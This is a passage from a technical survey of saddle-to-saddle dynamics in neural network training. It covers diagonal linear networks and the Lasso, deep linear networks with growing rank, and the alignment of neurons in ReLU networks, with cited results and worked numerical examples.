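| 0.6 | −0.4 | 4 | −0.63 |

At ρ = 0.4, x₂ jumps after x₃, although its initial correlation with the target was twice that of x₃. At ρ = 0.5, x₂ is correlated with the target only through x₁, and the network never uses it. At ρ = 0.6, s₂ has to fall from 0.5 to −1 before x₂ jumps, so the last jump comes very late.

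The row for ρ = 0.3 shows why the present correlations are not enough to predict the next jump. During the second plateau, x₃ has the larger correlation, 1 against 0.8, but x₂ jumps first because s₂ is already halfway to its limit. The loss curves downwards most steeply in the direction belonging to x₃, so this example contradicts the common belief that training leaves each saddle point along the steepest such direction. Pesme and Flammarion point out that this rule would turn training into orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method that does not always reach the solution of least ℓ1 norm.

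The weights store the head start. At τ = 0.25 with α = 10⁻⁴, β₂ is about 0.00005, which is too small to affect the loss, but on a logarithmic scale it is already halfway to its jump. As in the two-layer linear network, an observer could use such small values to forecast the next drop in the loss, though here they would also need the current correlations.

This complication disappears when the inputs are nearly uncorrelated. Pesme and Flammarion proved this for a true solution with r nonzero coefficients of clearly different sizes, provided every small group of inputs is close enough to uncorrelated. The network then learns the coefficients in r jumps, from largest to smallest, each at a time close to one over the coefficient's size.

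### An active coefficient can return to zero

With stronger correlations, the network can abandon an input that it has already learned to use. In an example adapted from Pesme and Flammarion, x₁ has variance 1, x₂ has variance 0.1, their covariance is 0.2, and the right coefficients are −0.2 and 2. The initial correlations are 0.2 and 0.16. Both are positive, although the right coefficient for x₁ is negative, because x₁ tends to be large when x₂ is. The algorithm gives this path:

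| Rescaled time τ | β₁ | β₂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.140 |
| 5 to 6.67 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.120 |
| 6.67 to 23.3 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.012 |
| after 23.3 | −0.2 | 2 | 0 |

The network first uses x₁ as a substitute for x₂. When s₂ reaches 1, the network could reach zero loss by changing β₁ from 0.2 to −0.2, but s₁ is 1 at that moment and changes continuously, so β₁ can only return to zero. The third plateau is long because s₁ must then fall from 1 to −1 before β₁ can become negative.

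The obstacle is the conserved quantity u₁² − v₁² = 2α². For β₁ to change sign, v₁ must pass through zero, where u₁ is back at its tiny starting value and has to grow again.

At τ = 6.67 the loss falls by 90 percent, but the number of active coefficients stays at one because the network replaces one input with another. In other simulations by Pesme and Flammarion, several coefficients return to zero at the same jump. So a drop in the loss does not always mean that the network has added structure, even in a model that follows the theory exactly. The smallest drop can also come first, as it nearly does here, so the network does not always learn in order of importance.

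### The link to the Lasso

The Lasso, a standard method for regression with few nonzero coefficients, minimizes L(β) + λ‖β‖₁, where a larger λ sets more coefficients to zero. At its solution, g_i is λ where β_i is positive, −λ where β_i is negative, and between the two where β_i is zero. The diagonal network satisfies a similar condition on the average of g_i from the start of training to τ, which is s_i/τ by the definition of s_i. This average is 1/τ where β_i is positive, −1/τ where β_i is negative, and between the two where β_i is zero.

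Training time thus corresponds to 1/λ, but the Lasso's condition applies to the correlations at a single solution, while the network's applies to their average over the path so far. In the uncorrelated example, β₁ has been 4 for three-quarters of the time up to τ = 1, and β₂ has been 2 for half of it, so the averaged coefficients are (3, 1, 0), the same as the Lasso solution with λ = 1. Just before τ = 1, the network's actual coefficients are (4, 2, 0), because a saddle point fits its chosen inputs without the shrinkage that the Lasso applies to every coefficient it uses. *Ground States and Singular Vectors of Convex Variational Regularization Methods* (2012) makes the same distinction for inverse scale space methods, which can recover a signal without the loss of contrast that a penalty causes.

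The algorithm also resembles the homotopy method for the Lasso, better known as least angle regression (LARS), which gradually lowers λ and computes the points at which coefficients enter or leave the solution. The Lasso's coefficients change continuously as λ decreases, whereas the network's coefficients jump. LARS can start from any point on its path, but the network's next saddle point depends on everything accumulated in s.

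*Incremental Learning in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Berthier, 2022) had already proved convergence to a piecewise-constant path under narrower assumptions. Each coefficient was u_i²/4, where u_i is a single weight, so it could not be negative. Every input had to correlate positively with the target, and no two inputs could correlate positively with each other. Together these conditions require at least as many examples as inputs, which rules out the case where many solutions fit perfectly.

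Under these assumptions the coefficients only grow, so no input drops out once it is active. Berthier notes that the same equations describe cooperating species in ecology, where the growth of one population helps the others. The returning coefficient in the example above needs competition, which comes from positively correlated inputs. Even with cooperation, larger coefficients don't always activate first. In one of Berthier's simulations with four inputs, the last coefficient to activate ended as the second largest and caused the largest drop in the loss.

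Berthier also proved that the time-averaged coefficients follow the Lasso path in this setting, and later extended the result to products of two weights and general data. *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path* (Berthier, 2025) showed that the match is exact in the limit if each Lasso coefficient, divided by its total penalty, changes in only one direction as the penalty falls. This condition held in 76 percent of 1,000 random problems with three examples and four inputs. In the others, the match is approximate. In the cases Berthier plotted, the Lasso objective at the averaged coefficients was within 4 percent of its minimum.

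### More layers and other starting weights

With two layers and equal starting sizes, every coefficient has the same distance to cover, from s_i = 0 to ±1. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to products of three or more weights, where the distance differs between coefficients depending on their starting weights. The time to activation is still the distance divided by the speed, which is given by the correlation. With three layers the waits are much longer, as in other three-layer networks that start small. In the diagonal network they grow as one over the starting scale.

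The final solution now minimizes a weighted ℓ1 norm, which penalizes coefficients less when they have less distance to cover. This can change which inputs the network uses. In a problem with two examples and four inputs, minimizing the ordinary ℓ1 norm selects x₃ and x₄, while halving the penalty on x₁ selects x₁ and x₄. Two deep networks trained on the same data can therefore learn different features in different orders, even in the limit of vanishing weights.

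Other papers extend the argument beyond regression. *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023) proves a similar result for transformers with diagonal attention weights, under stronger assumptions about the path. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) proves that its more general procedure for two-layer networks gives the same sequence of saddle points in the diagonal case.

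### How small must the starting weights be?

The theorem describes a limit and gives no rate at which real training approaches it. Pesme and Flammarion observed in their experiments that the approximation quickly gets worse after each saddle point. At any positive α, the jumps are smooth rises. As α shrinks, they sharpen as slowly as those of the two-layer linear network. In the uncorrelated example with α = 10⁻⁴, a coefficient's rise from 10 to 90 percent of its final value lasts about 24 percent as long as its predicted wait. Reducing this to 1 percent requires an α of about 10⁻⁹⁵.

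This explains why published simulations start from such small values. Pesme and Flammarion used α = 10⁻¹²⁰ for their main illustration, and compared 10⁻¹⁰ with 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to show the curves approaching the predicted steps. Zhao and colleagues started at 10⁻⁶⁰ and needed high-precision arithmetic software. Berthier's 2022 simulations started the coefficients at 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻²⁰, which correspond to weights of about 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Only the smaller start came close to the predicted staircase.

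Recognizable plateaus need much less. In the uncorrelated example with α = 0.01, between the jumps of x₁ and x₂, the loss slows to about 30 percent of its top speed in the second drop. With α = 10⁻⁴, it slows to less than 1 percent. *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* likewise reports some visible stages at α = 0.01 in a single diagonal attention head. A short predicted plateau is harder to see. In the example with the returning coefficient, even with α = 10⁻⁴, the loss between the first two drops still falls at about 30 percent of its top speed in the first drop, so it would be hard to tell from a training curve that the network had ever relied on x₁ alone.

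Large starting weights can remove the sequence here too. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) analyses training with weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights. With small starting weights and plentiful data, each coefficient activates after a time proportional to ln(1/α)/(|w*| − λ), where w* is its true value and λ is the strength of the decay, so coefficients with smaller true magnitudes activate later. With large starting weights, all the coefficients transition at the same time.

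The theorem also assumes gradient flow on the full training set, and Zhao and colleagues leave open how far their extension applies to finite steps or to optimizers such as Adam. Under gradient descent with finite steps, a coefficient whose two weights are zero stays at exactly zero, even on random batches, but the difference between the squared weights, which gradient flow conserves, drifts a little with each step. In the simulation by Zhao and colleagues, which used a learning rate of 0.1, one coefficient changed sign during training. Under gradient flow it would have shrunk back to its initial scale of about 10⁻¹²⁰ before changing sign, but with finite steps it did not get that small.

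## Deep linear networks and growing rank

A linear network with three or more layers still computes a single matrix, but from small weights it leaves the origin far more slowly than a two-layer network. It also learns its modes at more clearly separated times, even from starting weights too large to produce stages in a two-layer network. Simulations go further than the proofs, which for deep networks with random starting weights cover only the move from the origin to the next saddle point.

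### A flatter saddle point

Let L now stand for the number of layers, and suppose that the network has one weight per layer and should multiply its input by s. The loss is

½(s − w₁w₂⋯w_L)² = ½s² − s·w₁w₂⋯w_L + ½(w₁w₂⋯w_L)².

Near the origin, the loss depends on the weights mainly through the middle term, which is proportional to the product of L small weights. With two layers, this term is quadratic, so the second derivatives at the origin identify a direction that lowers the loss. With more layers, all derivatives below order L vanish there, including the second derivatives. Weights of 0.01 lower the loss by about 10⁻⁴ s in a two-layer network, but by only 10⁻⁸ s in a four-layer one.

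Weights that start equal stay equal, and gradient flow gives

dw/dt = w^(L−1) (s − w^L).

While w is small, this is approximately dw/dt = s·w^(L−1). For L = 2, the solution is the familiar exponential. For larger L, dividing by w^(L−1) and integrating gives

1/w^(L−2) = 1/w₀^(L−2) − (L − 2)st,

where w₀ is the starting weight. The right-hand side reaches zero at t = 1/((L − 2)·s·w₀^(L−2)), when w would become infinite. The approximation fails shortly before then, as w^L becomes comparable to s, so this time is a good estimate of the wait. The wait therefore grows as a power of 1/w₀ instead of its logarithm. With s = 1, the full equation gives these times for the network to become half trained:

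| Starting weight | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 5,000 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 500,000 |

The rise from 10 to 90 percent takes about 2.2 units of time with two layers and 1.8 with four, regardless of the initial weights. When the weights start at 0.01, the rise takes almost half as long as the wait for the two-layer network, but less than 1/2,000 as long as the wait for the four-layer network.

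The end of the long plateau is also harder to anticipate. Halfway through the plateau, the weights of the two-layer network have grown tenfold from 0.01, while those of the four-layer network have grown by only 41 percent. The four-layer weights don't reach tenfold growth until 99 percent of the plateau has passed. An observer could still forecast the drop by plotting 1/w², which falls in a straight line, but would have to know to plot that quantity.

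### Strict and non-strict saddle points

A saddle point is strict if the loss curves downwards in some direction, meaning the matrix of second derivatives has a negative eigenvalue. At a non-strict saddle point, no direction has negative curvature, and the loss decreases only through higher-order terms. Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2022), in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*, classified the saddle points of the squared-error loss as strict or non-strict. All saddle points are strict in two-layer networks, but deeper networks have both kinds. At every non-strict saddle point, the network computes the best possible fit at some limited rank.

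Some strict saddle points compute the same best fits as non-strict ones, so the loss on a plateau does not determine how long the plateau will last. For example, a four-layer linear network with one weight per layer has zero output and zero gradient at both (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Near the first point, all four weights have to grow together, which takes a power-law time. Near the second, the two middle weights are already large, so the outer two make each other grow exponentially, as in a two-layer network.

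Achour and colleagues tested whether the distinction between strict and non-strict saddle points matters for the Adam optimizer. They trained five-layer linear networks on random pairs of inputs and outputs, starting some runs near a strict saddle point and others near a non-strict one. The starting distance was about 10 percent of the saddle point's norm, which is not unusually close. Adam quickly left the strict saddle points. Near the non-strict ones, most runs spent many epochs (passes through the data) on a plateau before the loss fell significantly. Someone watching such a run might mistake the plateau for a minimum and stop training.

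Training need not pass near these points. Achour and colleagues reinterpreted an earlier convergence proof to show that gradient descent encounters no non-strict saddle points when a deep linear network is wide enough and starts from Xavier initialization, a standard random scheme. The long plateaus depend on smaller initial weights.

### Why depth separates the modes

A two-layer network learns two modes of similar strength at overlapping times because both grow exponentially from the beginning. Suppose the strengths are 3 and 2.5 and the weights start at 0.01. While the strong mode's weights grow a hundredfold, the weak mode's grow about 46-fold, to 0.46, so the weak mode is already affecting the loss. In a four-layer network, a mode's relative growth rate increases as the mode gets larger, which widens the gap between the two. By the time the strong mode escapes, the weak mode's weights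 have grown by a factor of only 1/√(1 − 2.5/3), or about 2.4.

Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, turned this into a condition on the starting weights. They count two modes as learned incrementally if the stronger one reaches a chosen fraction of its final value before the weaker one passes a much smaller fraction. With two layers, the largest starting weights that allow this shrink exponentially as the ratio of the modes' strengths approaches one. With three or more layers, they shrink only as a power of the difference between that ratio and one.

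Suppose that the strong mode must be 90 percent learned before the weak one is 10 percent learned, and that the weak one has strength 1. Solving the equation then gives the largest starting weight that keeps the two stages apart:

| Ratio of strengths | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| 1.2 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.22 |
| 1.05 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.12 |

Deeper networks need not take longer to train either, if each network starts no smaller than necessary. For the ratio of 1.05, the weak mode is half learned after about 46 units of time in the two-layer network and 37 in the four-layer one. Adding the third layer gives most of the benefit. When the strengths are close together, the bound on the starting product is proportional to the cube of their relative gap with three layers, to the square with four, and to the gap itself in the limit of many layers.

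These figures assume that the modes do not interact. Gissin and colleagues showed that the same equation governs a product of whole matrices when each matrix starts as a small multiple of the identity, the target is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, and the loss compares every entry with the target. A random start does not meet these conditions exactly, so the number of units per layer matters as well as the size of each weight.

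### Three regimes of initialization

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) studied networks with hidden layers of width w. The weights start as independent Gaussians with variance w^(−γ), so a larger γ means smaller initial weights. They asked how the distances from the starting point to the nearest saddle point and the nearest global minimum change as the width grows.

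One way to reach a saddle point is to set the first and last layers to zero. With n₀ inputs and n_L outputs, this changes (n₀ + n_L)w weights, so the squared distance is about (n₀ + n_L)w^(1−γ). If γ is greater than 1, the distance shrinks as the network gets wider. With five inputs, five outputs and γ = 2, the distance falls from about 1 at width 10 to about 0.1 at width 1,000. The nearest minimum stays at a distance of order one.

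In the lazy regime, where γ is less than 1, wider networks start closer to a minimum and farther from the saddle points. The earlier layers together multiply their input by a large factor, so a tiny change to the last layer is enough to reach a minimum. At γ = 1, both distances stay of order one as width grows. Jacot and colleagues identify this case with the mean-field limit, a standard way of scaling wide networks so that they still learn features.

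The simulations of all three cases used four-layer networks of widths 10, 100 and 1,000, with ten random seeds for each. The target was a diagonal matrix with entries 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and the training data were 100 random inputs with exact outputs. Gradient descent ran for 50,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001.

With γ below 1, the loss fell exponentially in the networks of width 100 and 1,000, and the plateaus disappeared as width increased. With γ = 1, even the wide networks first approached a saddle point, and their plateaus were about equally long at widths 100 and 1,000. With γ above 1, the plateaus lengthened with width. In every case, runs with different seeds differed less in wider networks, so the staged curves did not result from particular random initializations.

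Jacot and colleagues also tracked the matrix that each network computed. In the staged runs, its rank rose one step at a time, and the sum of its singular values jumped at the same moments. The gradient norm fell towards zero as training approached a saddle and rose again as it left. These are three signs of a stage besides the loss, but measuring the rank requires a threshold below which a singular value counts as zero. Jacot and colleagues used 0.1.

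In another experiment, networks were trained on 20 percent of the entries of a 30 × 30 matrix of rank one. Networks in the lazy regime learned matrices of almost full rank and did no better on test error than predicting zero everywhere. Networks in the saddle-to-saddle regime reached test error close to zero.

### The first path and the conjecture about the rest

For their main theorem, Jacot and colleagues fixed the width and scaled a random Gaussian initialization by a factor α that goes to zero. They allowed any smooth convex loss on the matrix the network computes, as long as the zero matrix does not minimize it. They also assumed that the loss gradient at the zero matrix has a unique largest singular value.

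Under these conditions, the path out of the origin converges to the path of a network with one unit per hidden layer. After a rotation of the hidden layers that leaves the output unchanged, this narrow network is a subset of the wide network's connections, and all other weights stay at zero in the limit. The escape time grows as ln(1/α) with two layers and as α^(−(L−2)) with L > 2 layers, as in the scalar equation.

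The theorem holds with probability one for networks with two or three layers. For deeper networks, Jacot and colleagues proved only that this probability is at least one half, because they could not rule out that training gets stuck at the origin or at a saddle point connected to it. They expect the true probability to be one at every depth.

The narrow network settles at a point where its own gradient vanishes, normally the best fit of rank one. If the target needs a higher rank, this point is a saddle in the wide network, because the dormant units could still reduce the loss. Jacot and colleagues conjecture that training then leaves the saddle along the path of a network with two units per hidden layer, then three, and so on until it reaches a global minimum. The narrow networks of each width form an invariant manifold of the wide network, and training would follow these manifolds in order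 of width.

Two obstacles prevent the same proof from covering the second step. The first is that training determines the direction from which it approaches the next saddle point, and this could be an exceptional direction from which it would not escape in the fastest way. At the origin, a random start avoids such directions with probability one for two or three layers and at least one half for more. Adding noise near the next saddle point could solve this problem, but would change the algorithm. The second obstacle arises only with three or more layers. The loss is flat to second order in all directions at the origin, but at the rank-one saddle point it curves upwards in the directions that would spoil the existing fit and stays flat in others, so the analysis of the first escape does not apply.

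### A greedy search over ranks

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) had described much the same path as an algorithm called greedy low-rank learning in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*. They studied a symmetric network that computes UUᵀ, where U is the weight matrix. The algorithm starts from the zero matrix and finds the direction in which adding a small rank-one piece would reduce the loss fastest. It adds a tiny amount of that piece and trains until the gradient vanishes. If the result is not a minimum, it adds another piece and trains again. Earlier pieces keep changing during later rounds, unlike in simpler greedy methods that fix each direction once it is chosen.

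Li and colleagues proved that gradient flow follows the first round of this algorithm as the starting weights go to zero. They extended this to later rounds only by assuming that training approaches each saddle point from a suitable direction, which Jacot and colleagues also left unproven. In experiments on a 20 × 20 matrix of rank three, with 30 percent of its entries observed, gradient descent came closer to the greedy path as the starting weights shrank. Networks with three or more layers passed much closer to the predicted saddle points than two-layer networks with the same starting scale.

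The greedy description also settled a dispute about which solution training reaches when many fit the data. The diagonal network ends at the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm. For a matrix, the corresponding quantity is the nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that training from tiny weights minimizes it. Li and colleagues constructed a counterexample, a 4 × 4 symmetric matrix with some entries missing. The solution with the smallest nuclear norm has rank two and nuclear norm 400. Gradient flow from vanishingly small initial weights ends at a rank-one solution with entries as large as 10,000 and a nuclear norm of 20,002. It stops there because the rank-one solution found in the first round already fits the data perfectly, so the rank never grows to two.

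### How much of the path each proof covers

Several authors have proved every step in two-layer networks under narrower conditions. *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks* (Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien, 2019) starts with weights of size e^(−δ), aligned with the modes, and measures time in units of δ. As δ grows, a mode of strength σ switches on at rescaled time 1/σ, and between switches the network computes the best fit of the current rank.

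They proved a similar result for gradient descent with finite steps. The usual way to extend a continuous result is to argue that small steps stay near the continuous path, but that argument covers only a fixed length of time, and the waits here grow without limit. Their condition on the learning rate depends on the gaps between modes. For modes with strengths of 3 and 1, the learning rate must be below about 0.17, and for 3 and 2.5 it must be below 0.04.

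Gidel and colleagues replace the assumption of whitened inputs with the weaker condition mentioned for the two-layer solution, that the inputs vary along the modes' input patterns. On a scale from 0 to 1, they measured a mismatch with this condition of about 0.03 for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 0.17 for ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection. The departure from whitening was about 0.7 for all three. The weaker condition is therefore much closer to real data than whitening is, but the theorem for continuous time requires the mismatch to shrink to zero as the starting weights do, and the theorem for finite steps requires it to be exactly zero.

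Min and Vidal (2025), in *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow*, did not need to assume alignment in the symmetric two-layer case, where gradient flow has an exact solution from any start. For each rank, they give a time interval in which the network stays within a chosen error of the best matrix of that rank. For modes of strength 3 and 1, an aligned start with both singular values at 10⁻⁶, and an error of 0.1, their formula guarantees a nearly rank-one matrix from t = 3.1 to t = 5.8. Someone who wants the rank-one approximation could use this interval to decide when to stop training.

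Both results concern a loss that depends on the whole target matrix. In matrix sensing, the loss depends only on a limited number of measurements of the target, each a weighted sum of its entries. Jin and colleagues followed the entire trajectory for this problem in 2023, and Kumar and Haupt list that work among the rigorous proofs of saddle-to-saddle dynamics in two-layer networks under assumptions about the data. Kumar and Haupt's own theorem covers a much broader class of networks, including deep linear ones, but only describes the trajectory from the origin to the next saddle point.

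| Work | Network | Starting weights | Part of the path proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidel and colleagues | Two layers | Aligned, vanishing | Every step |
| Min and Vidal | Two layers, symmetric | General, small | Every step, with time intervals |
| Jin and colleagues | Two layers, matrix sensing | Small | Every step |
| Gissin and colleagues | Any depth | Small multiple of the identity | Every step, by an exact equation |
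| Li and colleagues | Two layers, symmetric | General, vanishing | First step; later ones if the approach is suitable |
| Li and colleagues | Three or more layers | Vanishing multiple of the identity | First step |
| Jacot and colleagues | Any depth | Random, vanishing | First step, with probability at least one half beyond three layers |

None of these proofs covers the full sequence of rank increases in a network with three or more layers trained from random initialization. The evidence that such a network's rank grows one step at a time comes from simulations with small matrices and targets with a few well-separated modes.

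## ReLU networks and targets built from parts

In a linear network, the data determine the modes before training starts. A ReLU network has no such fixed modes, because each neuron responds only to the examples on one side of a boundary, and the boundary moves as the neuron learns. Researchers have proved what path training takes from start to finish for a few special datasets. For deeper networks and more general data, the proofs go no further than the first saddle point after the origin.

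### Neurons turn before they grow

A two-layer ReLU network computes h(x) = Σ a_j max(0, w_j·x), where the vector w_j holds the incoming weights of neuron j and a_j is its output weight. If the loss is half the mean squared error over n examples, gradient flow gives

dw_j/dt = a_j D_j,  da_j/dt = w_j·D_j,

with D_j = (1/n) Σ (y_k − h(x_k)) x_k. The sum runs only over the examples that activate neuron j, those with w_j·x_k > 0. These are the two-weight equations again, with D_j in place of the mode strength. They conserve a_j² − ‖w_j‖², so a neuron that starts with its two sides equal in size keeps them equal, and its output weight keeps its sign c_j, which is +1 or −1.

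Now split w_j into its length and a vector v_j of length one that gives its direction:

dv_j/dt = c_j (D_j − (D_j·v_j) v_j),  d ln‖w_j‖/dt = c_j D_j·v_j.

The first of these is the alignment equation. Neither right-hand side contains the length of w_j, so a tiny neuron turns as fast as a large one, but a neuron that starts at scale λ takes a time of about ln(1/λ)/‖D_j‖ to grow to ordinary size. While all the neurons are small, h is close to zero and D_j depends only on which examples activate the neuron. Neurons with the same sign that respond to the same examples therefore turn towards the same direction.

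*Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2022) illustrates this with two training examples, an input of −0.5 with target −1 and an input of 2 with target 1. Adding a second coordinate of 1 to allow for a bias gives the input vectors (−0.5, 1) and (2, 1), which are at right angles. Consider a neuron with a positive output weight that responds to the second example. If it responds only to that example, its D_j is (1, 0.5), which points at the example. If it also responds to the first example, its D_j is (1.25, 0), which turns the neuron away from the first example until it stops responding to that example. In both cases the neuron ends up pointing along (2, 1). Neurons with negative output weights that respond to the first example end up pointing along (−0.5, 1) for the same reason. The remaining neurons either are inactive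 from the start or shrink until neither example activates them, and they have no further effect.

Neurons turn quickly. A positive neuron that responds only to the second example and starts 60 degrees away from it is within 2.3 degrees of it after three units of time. By then it has grown only 21-fold, so if its initial length was 10⁻⁶, it is still far too small to affect the loss.

The positive group has ‖D‖ = 1.12 and the negative group 0.56, so the negative group takes about twice as long to grow. The loss starts at 0.5, falls to 0.25 when the positive group fits its example, and reaches zero when the negative group fits the other. In a simulation by Boursier and colleagues with 60 neurons, training left the first plateau after about 5,000 iterations and the second after about 11,000. Between the two data points, the final function is the straight line that joins them. Outside them it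 has half that slope, so its only kinks are at the data points.

### Two drops for any number of orthogonal examples

Boursier and colleagues proved that training follows the same course for any number of orthogonal inputs, if the starting weights are small enough and there are enough neurons. The timing depends on the vector D₊, which is (1/n) Σ y_k x_k over the examples with positive targets, and on D₋, the same sum over those with negative targets. If D₊ is longer, one group of neurons aligns with it and fits all the positive targets at a time near ln(1/λ)/‖D₊‖. The network then stays near a saddle point until about ln(1/λ)/‖D₋‖, when a second group fits all the negative targets.

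Ten orthogonal inputs of length one, six with target 1 and four with target −1, would thus produce two drops in the loss, from 0.5 to 0.2 and from 0.2 to zero. A group of neurons that acts as a single neuron fits all six positive examples at once. So the effective width does change in steps, but a step need not correspond to anything a person would pick out as a separate item in the data.

The proof needs at least one positive neuron that initially responds to every example with a positive target, and at least one negative neuron that does the same for the negative targets. A random neuron responds to all six of a given set of orthogonal inputs with probability 1/64, so the required width grows exponentially with the number of examples. With fewer neurons, Boursier and colleagues expect the network to learn a function with more kinks, with one saddle point per kink. When they used larger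 starting weights, the two fitting phases merged and the intermediate saddle point disappeared, but the network seemed to reach the same kind of solution.

The proof relies on orthogonal inputs because they let a group of neurons grow without changing direction. In the paper's simulations on other data, neurons turned again while they grew, which the proof does not cover. The proof extends to nearly orthogonal inputs only if the overlap between them is about as small as the starting weights.

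### When early alignment prevents a full fit

Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly described early alignment in 2018 with a heuristic argument. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, proved a version for general data. They define G(v) = v·D(v) for every direction v, computing D(v) with the network's output set to zero. Positive neurons move to increase G and negative neurons move to decrease it, except for neurons that no example activates. The theorem assumes that G itself has no saddle points, and the initialization scale it requires does not depend on the network's width. In most of the datasets where the full course of training has been worked out, G has only one or two directions where neurons can settle.

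Having few directions keeps the learned function simple, but fitting the targets may later require a direction that no neuron points in any more. For example, two ReLU neurons can exactly fit the V shape formed by inputs −0.9, 0 and 0.9 with targets 1, 0.1 and 1, where each input again has an added coordinate of 1 for the bias. But because all the targets are positive and all the input vectors have positive inner products with one another, every positive neuron that responds to at least one input initially turns towards the same direction, (0, 1). The group grows until it fits the least-squares line, which is flat at 0.7. The loss falls from 0.335 to 0.09 and stays there.

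Training stops here because none of the neurons can reduce the remaining errors, which are 0.3, −0.6 and 0.3. A small positive neuron that responded to only one of the two outer inputs would reduce the error there and grow, but no such neuron remains after alignment. Negative neurons may still point in any direction, but subtracting a little of a ReLU cannot lower the loss, because a ReLU is convex and its average value at the two outer points is therefore never less than its value at the middle point. Boursier and Flammarion proved that training ends this way for a range of such datasets and for networks of any width. Earlier guarantees that very wide networks reach zero loss do not apply, because they require a differentiable activation function or infinitely many data points.

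This endpoint looks the same as a plateau on a loss curve. Saddle-to-saddle theory predicts another drop only if some dormant unit can still move in a direction that reduces the loss, which depends on the directions of the dormant units' weight vectors.

More data can make the problem more common. The follow-up paper *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024) shows that with many examples, G approaches its average over the data distribution. This average has few places for neurons to settle when the underlying relationship is simple. Under a restricted data model with d input dimensions, a network of any width ends close to the least-squares solution once the number of examples exceeds roughly d³ log d. When the true relationship is linear, this failure to fit every example is harmless because the least-squares solution is the desired estimate of that relationship.

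### From the origin to the next saddle point

Alignment requires homogeneity, not ReLU neurons in particular. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a factor c multiplies its output by c^L for some fixed L. Kumar and Haupt (2024), in *Directional Convergence Near Small Initializations and Saddles in Two-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved alignment for L = 2, which includes two-layer ReLU networks. For the squared loss, weights near the origin move to increase the neural correlation function, the sum over examples of the target times the network's output. Either their direction converges to a point where this function has zero slope along the sphere, or they shrink to nearly zero. In one of their experiments, 20 neurons with squared ReLU activations settled into their final directions over 50,000 iterations, while the loss barely changed.

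Kumar and Haupt later proved that the path from the origin to the next saddle point depends on the starting weights only through the direction they converged to. Under some conditions, neurons with zero weights in that direction also stay dormant until the next saddle point. They show this in a network of 50 neurons that square their input, trained to imitate a network with two such neurons. The few neurons that stood out just before the first drop in the loss were the ones active after it. The proof requires gradients to change smoothly, which excludes ordinary ReLU networks but allows squared ReLUs.

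At the next saddle point, the dormant neurons behave much as all the neurons did at the origin, except that they now correlate with the residual instead of the target. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* proves that they stay small for a long time and again converge in direction, including in deep networks. The proof is harder here because the output is no longer homogeneous in the dormant weights alone, so Kumar and Haupt split the output, close to the saddle point, into a part that is homogeneous in those weights and a part that does not contain them. After the network escaped this saddle point, they observed it approaching another where some neurons were still dormant, but they did not prove that it must.

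Neuron Pursuit is a training algorithm based on this picture. It starts with one neuron in each layer and trains until the loss stops falling. It then uses the correlation with the residual to choose where to add a neuron and which small weights to give it, and trains the enlarged network again. This is the nonlinear counterpart of greedy low-rank learning. The algorithm can train networks successfully, but that does not show that ordinary gradient descent on a full-sized network would learn the same neurons in the same order.

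### Deep ReLU networks leave the origin almost at rank one

In a deep linear network, every layer has rank one as training leaves the origin. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, proved a weaker form of this for deep ReLU networks. They study escape directions, along which the weights can grow without changing direction, and assign each one a speed. In layer ℓ of the fastest escape direction, the largest singular value exceeds every other by a factor that grows at least as fast as ℓ^(1/4), up to a constant that depends on the data. The ReLUs also have less effect in deeper layers, where most of their inputs are positive.

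The fourth root grows slowly, so the factor for layer 16 is only twice that for layer 1. The constant can also be large. Let R be the size of the data matrix times the size of the loss gradient at zero output, divided by the escape speed, and let c = R√(2 ln R). For layers with ℓ > c², the theorem guarantees that the singular values other than the largest contribute at most a fraction 8c/(√ℓ − c) of the layer's sum of squared singular values.

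The same paper gives a small example with eight points spaced evenly on a circle, where the loss gradient alternates in sign from each point to the next. In a three-layer network, the fastest direction with rank one in every layer has speed 0.414. A direction whose first layer has rank two reaches 0.5, because four neurons can respond to both ends of one axis, while a single ReLU responds to only one side. Gradient descent found the faster direction more often in wider networks. With a speed of 0.5, R is 16 and c is about 38, so the bound would drop below 100 percent only after about layer 115,000 if deeper networks escaped no faster.

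The theorem therefore supports the idea that later layers tend towards rank one, but the experiments are more informative about how close they come at realistic depths. Bantzis and colleagues trained a six-layer network on MNIST and saw two plateaus. After the first escape, each layer had a single dominant singular value, most clearly in layers four to six, and a second one emerged towards the end of training. The plateaus were less distinct in a four-layer network, which suggests that ReLU networks may need depth as well as small initialization to show clear stages.

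The proof covers only the escape from the origin, and even there it assumes that training finds the fastest direction. This is hard to guarantee because finding that direction is NP-hard even in shallow networks. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that later stages raise the bottleneck rank one step at a time. The bottleneck rank is the smallest number of intermediate values that all of a network's information could pass through without changing the function it computes.

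### Leap complexity

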